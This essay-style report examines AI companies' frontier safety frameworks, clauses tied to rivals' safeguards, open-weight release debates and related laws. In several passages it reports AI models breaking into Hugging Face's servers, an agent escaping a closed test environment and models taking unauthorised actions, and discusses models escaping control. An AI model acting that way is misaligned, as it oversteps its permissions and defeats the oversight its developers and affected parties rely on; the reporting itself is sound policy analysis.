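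Supporters of openness argue that outsiders can inspect and repair open systems. The best evidence for this concerns code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that, in its first week, a project by Trail of Bits and OpenAI found hundreds of bugs in open source software and proposed 64 changes to 19 projects. The later audit of OpenClaw was part of the same project. This work would have been much harder for outsiders without access to the code.

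This argument applies only partly to models. An engineer can read a permission check and see that a line is missing, but nobody can check a model's refusals the same way by reading its billions of numerical weights. Researchers can still run many more tests on a downloaded model than on one they reach through a company's website, but that is a smaller advantage than being able to read the code. The bug-hunters at Trail of Bits also relied on GPT-5.5-Cyber, a closed OpenAI model, so their results support open code more than open weights.

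Openness also gives users control. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, and can keep a version it has tested for as long as it likes. Nvidia recommends local models and open agent code for similar reasons in *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026). Defenders who use their own copies don't need a supplier's permission either.

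One argument for staged release is that nobody can recall published weights. A developer might first offer a model only through its own servers, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights if the risks looked manageable. CFG proposes tiers of this kind that let a developer release more as it demonstrates more safety. The strongest evidence for caution is the persistence that 10a Labs measured. OpenClaw's developers can send their users a fix for a bad release, but a model developer can't repair copies that people have altered and stored. CFG acknowledged in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not yet happened, but argued that waiting for it would be a harmful way to find out whether it could.

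Tiers make the most sense for the most capable models, where a mistake would do the most harm, and much less sense for small models that add little to what is already available. The case for tiers is weak for agent software, because publishing the code exposes flaws that its developers can then fix.

Whether staged release works also depends on competitors. CFG points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In its example from 2025, Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose because those benchmarks don't measure that danger. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the company that waited has lost users and prevented little of the harm.

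## AI companies' safety frameworks: what was copied and what was changed

The fear of losing users to a less careful rival has also shaped the rules that AI companies write for themselves. A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company sets out the safeguards it will require if its most advanced models develop dangerous capabilities. A company might promise, for example, that if a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the company will block requests for such help and protect the model's weights from theft. The company decides whether a model has reached that point and whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the policy.

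### How Anthropic's policy spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and hoped that others would borrow from it. A year later, it described its goal as offering an example for companies writing their own policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Shanghai AI Lab, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research centre GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

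These companies took Anthropic's general plan and wrote their own text. Nearly all the frameworks name a few dangerous capabilities, describe how the company will test for them, set out safeguards and state who makes the decisions. The details vary a great deal. Anthropic began with numbered safety levels, while OpenAI rated each type of risk from low to critical. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so a model may fall below it simply because a similar one exists elsewhere.

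Safety frameworks spread partly because of Anthropic's example and partly because of a commitment to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones that month.

Companies can now start from a sample framework that METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote for an imaginary developer. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice and put it in the public domain, so anyone may copy it and delete the demanding parts.

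### When safeguards are not ready

The hardest test of a framework comes when a model is ready before its safeguards are. Anthropic's answer has changed like this:

| Version | What happens if safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic temporarily pauses the training of more powerful models |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model, but may lower the required safeguards if a rival's are weaker |
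| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a clearer statement that Anthropic may also choose to pause in other situations |

In the 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic described a pause as an implicit requirement of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

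Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet the policy also states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped its promise in expectation of careless rivals, before any had forced it to choose.

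Some smaller changes also loosened the policy. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and eight days later announced that this level was in force for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users rather than the few employees who could steal a model. That may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the rule to match the protections it had ready.

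Other changes made the rules stricter. The 2024 version added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Since February 2026 Anthropic has had to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version, but it also stopped giving the unredacted version to all staff with ordinary clearance and now gives it to at least 200 employees.

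Outsiders now learn more about Anthropic's decisions than they did in 2023, but the policy constrains those decisions less. A published report can embarrass a company that releases a risky model, whereas the old rule would have required the company to wait.

OpenAI kept more of its original rule. Its 2023 framework barred it from releasing models that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and from further developing those that still posed a critical risk. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

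In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI removed the two lower risk levels and stopped tracking a model's ability to persuade people. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but the blogger thezvi found this reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also added a clause about rivals.

OpenAI's rules became more demanding in practice in 2026. In August, after two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of development to new safeguards. The extra monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical, because it could find and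 exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. This would move one of the main checks from release to training, even for models below the Critical level. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize them.

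### Clauses that depend on rivals

At least six of the 13 frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined took competitors' models into account when judging risk. This was rare at first. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

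OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added clauses about rivals in 2025. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also stay more protective than the other company. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still allowed weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable.

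Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3 (the scores are invented). If the other conditions held, OpenAI's clause would let it drop to 4, still above the rival. Anthropic's 2025 clause did not require it to stay ahead of the rival, so Anthropic could have dropped to 3. The least careful company would influence everyone else's safeguards even if it convinced no one that its own were adequate.

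Anthropic's current policy replaces that clause with three commitments:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** If all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if it has to.
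- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" models are those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose help with research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. None of the three commitments requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, a likely situation in a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

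### Why matching a rival can raise the risk

The companies argue that extra safeguards achieve little once an equally dangerous model is available without them. A terrorist whom one company turns away could use the other company's model. Unlike the firm in the first section's inequality, the companies do count h, the harm to others, in these clauses, but they assume that it is close to zero because the harm would happen anyway. Williams and colleagues suspect that the expense and delay of strict safeguards are a further reason for the clauses, though no framework mentions this.

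The first objection is that a company can't easily tell whether a rival's model meets the conditions. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about someone else's model. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret and may exaggerate their models' abilities. A company under pressure to release also has a motive to believe its competitor is careless.

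Even a correct assessment would not guarantee that the total risk stayed the same. Williams and colleagues consider several kinds of harm:

- **Misuse.** An attacker may not know about the other model or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone.
- **Accidents.** These increase with the number of users. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. If a second company with 100 million conversations a day lowers its safeguards to that level, there will be about 100 more cases every day.
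- **Loss of control.** If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second nearly doubles the danger. Escaped models might also help each other.

Small changes can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each make a change that raises the total risk by 10%, the risk ends up about 61% higher, although each company could call its own change small.

Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues compare it to a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the others would have made the worker ill anyway, but some legal systems would still hold all the owners liable. A company that had recognised a danger and then weakened its protection against it would also find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

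The best defence of these clauses is that a company may abandon a rigid promise entirely when it becomes too burdensome, whereas a clause like OpenAI's at least sets conditions and requires an announcement. That is a good reason to publish exceptions in advance, but the objection remains that the company itself decides whether the exception applies.

### Public codes for how models behave

Some companies also publish codes that describe how their models should respond to users. OpenAI calls its code the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI placed its code in the public domain in February 2025 and Anthropic did the same in January 2026, both under a Creative Commons dedication. Anyone may therefore copy either code, change it and train a model on the result without asking permission or giving credit. Microsoft published a draft code for its own models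 in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task.

No large AI company is known to have adopted a competitor's code as its own. Copying the text is easy, but a company still has to train a model to follow it, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish everything they know about how to do that. A developer may also prefer its own wording because the code determines a product's character, and companies compete partly on that character. The safety frameworks spread much further without any such licence, since copyright protects wording but not the idea of linking safeguards to capabilities.

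### Did Anthropic's delay pull rivals upwards?

Companies can copy strict practices as well as weak ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls copying strict ones a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If so, competition for talented staff works a little like a gatekeeper, by encouraging companies to adopt responsible practices. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, and it applies best to practices that job candidates can see.

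The essay, published on 30 November 2026, accompanied a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, will not start until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. InfoQ reported that Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

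OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not suggest a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. The proposal supported the same cause as Anthropic's but did not match the delay or the 14-day wait.

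OpenAI had already stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had also paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a pause. Both companies were reacting to similar accidents, so the two pauses are weak evidence that one company copied the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of such one-off decisions.

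The use of outside evaluators offers better evidence that companies raise each other's standards. In the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a comparable trial with METR and three other groups. But a White House accord had recommended similar steps between the two announcements, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic, since Amodei credits OpenAI in a footnote to his essay with assessing the risks of internal training and use as early as summer 2026.

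The delay probably has little practical effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes it as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland writes, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but by early December it was too soon to tell whether any of them would follow.

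### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California and New York have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The three set different kinds of floor:

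| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Write a framework, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
| Who defines acceptable risk | The company | The company | The company, under review by the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

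California's SB 53 makes AI companies follow their own safety frameworks but doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks. If a framework promises a pause when safeguards are late, the company can't break that promise by releasing the model. But it can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

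A company can also keep its legal promises separate from its more ambitious ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate documents, and the company has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well. The legal duty to follow a published framework probably applies most directly to the compliance document. If so, Anthropic could revise the better-known policy without changing what California can enforce.

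The EU code comes closest to setting a minimum standard for safety itself, because a company that judges the risks unacceptable may not simply go ahead. Much still depends on how strictly the AI Office reviews those judgements. Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether a company may justify weaker safety measures by pointing to a rival. The code seems to allow such comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft, but is less clear about other safeguards.

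Amodei argues that any US federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further in most areas. A federal ceiling would prevent a California effect in AI safety.

### The antitrust problem with a common minimum

Companies could try to agree on a minimum safety standard themselves, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. If three leading developers promised each other not to train a new model for a year, customers would have fewer new products to choose from. A regulator might see them as a cartel restricting output, even if their only motive was safety.

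*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust investigation can deter useful cooperation, even when that cooperation is legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation they would allow. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors the same year. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legal protection modelled on existing rules for shared research and information.

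Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and companies can share reports of accidents without deciding together what to sell. An agreed pause is much harder to defend because it directly limits competition. A company that publishes a strict policy and leaves others to copy it has not made an agreement with anyone. This makes forking a framework legally safer than negotiating one, but it also lets each company change its mind without breaking a promise to the others.

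The legal caution is reasonable. Some readers quoted by InfoQ suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would protect them from Google, Chinese companies and developers of open models. The Southern railway cartel also solved a real coordination problem and then kept the gains. A minimum standard set by law would bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and legislators could hear from people other than the companies that would profit from the rules.

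*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.
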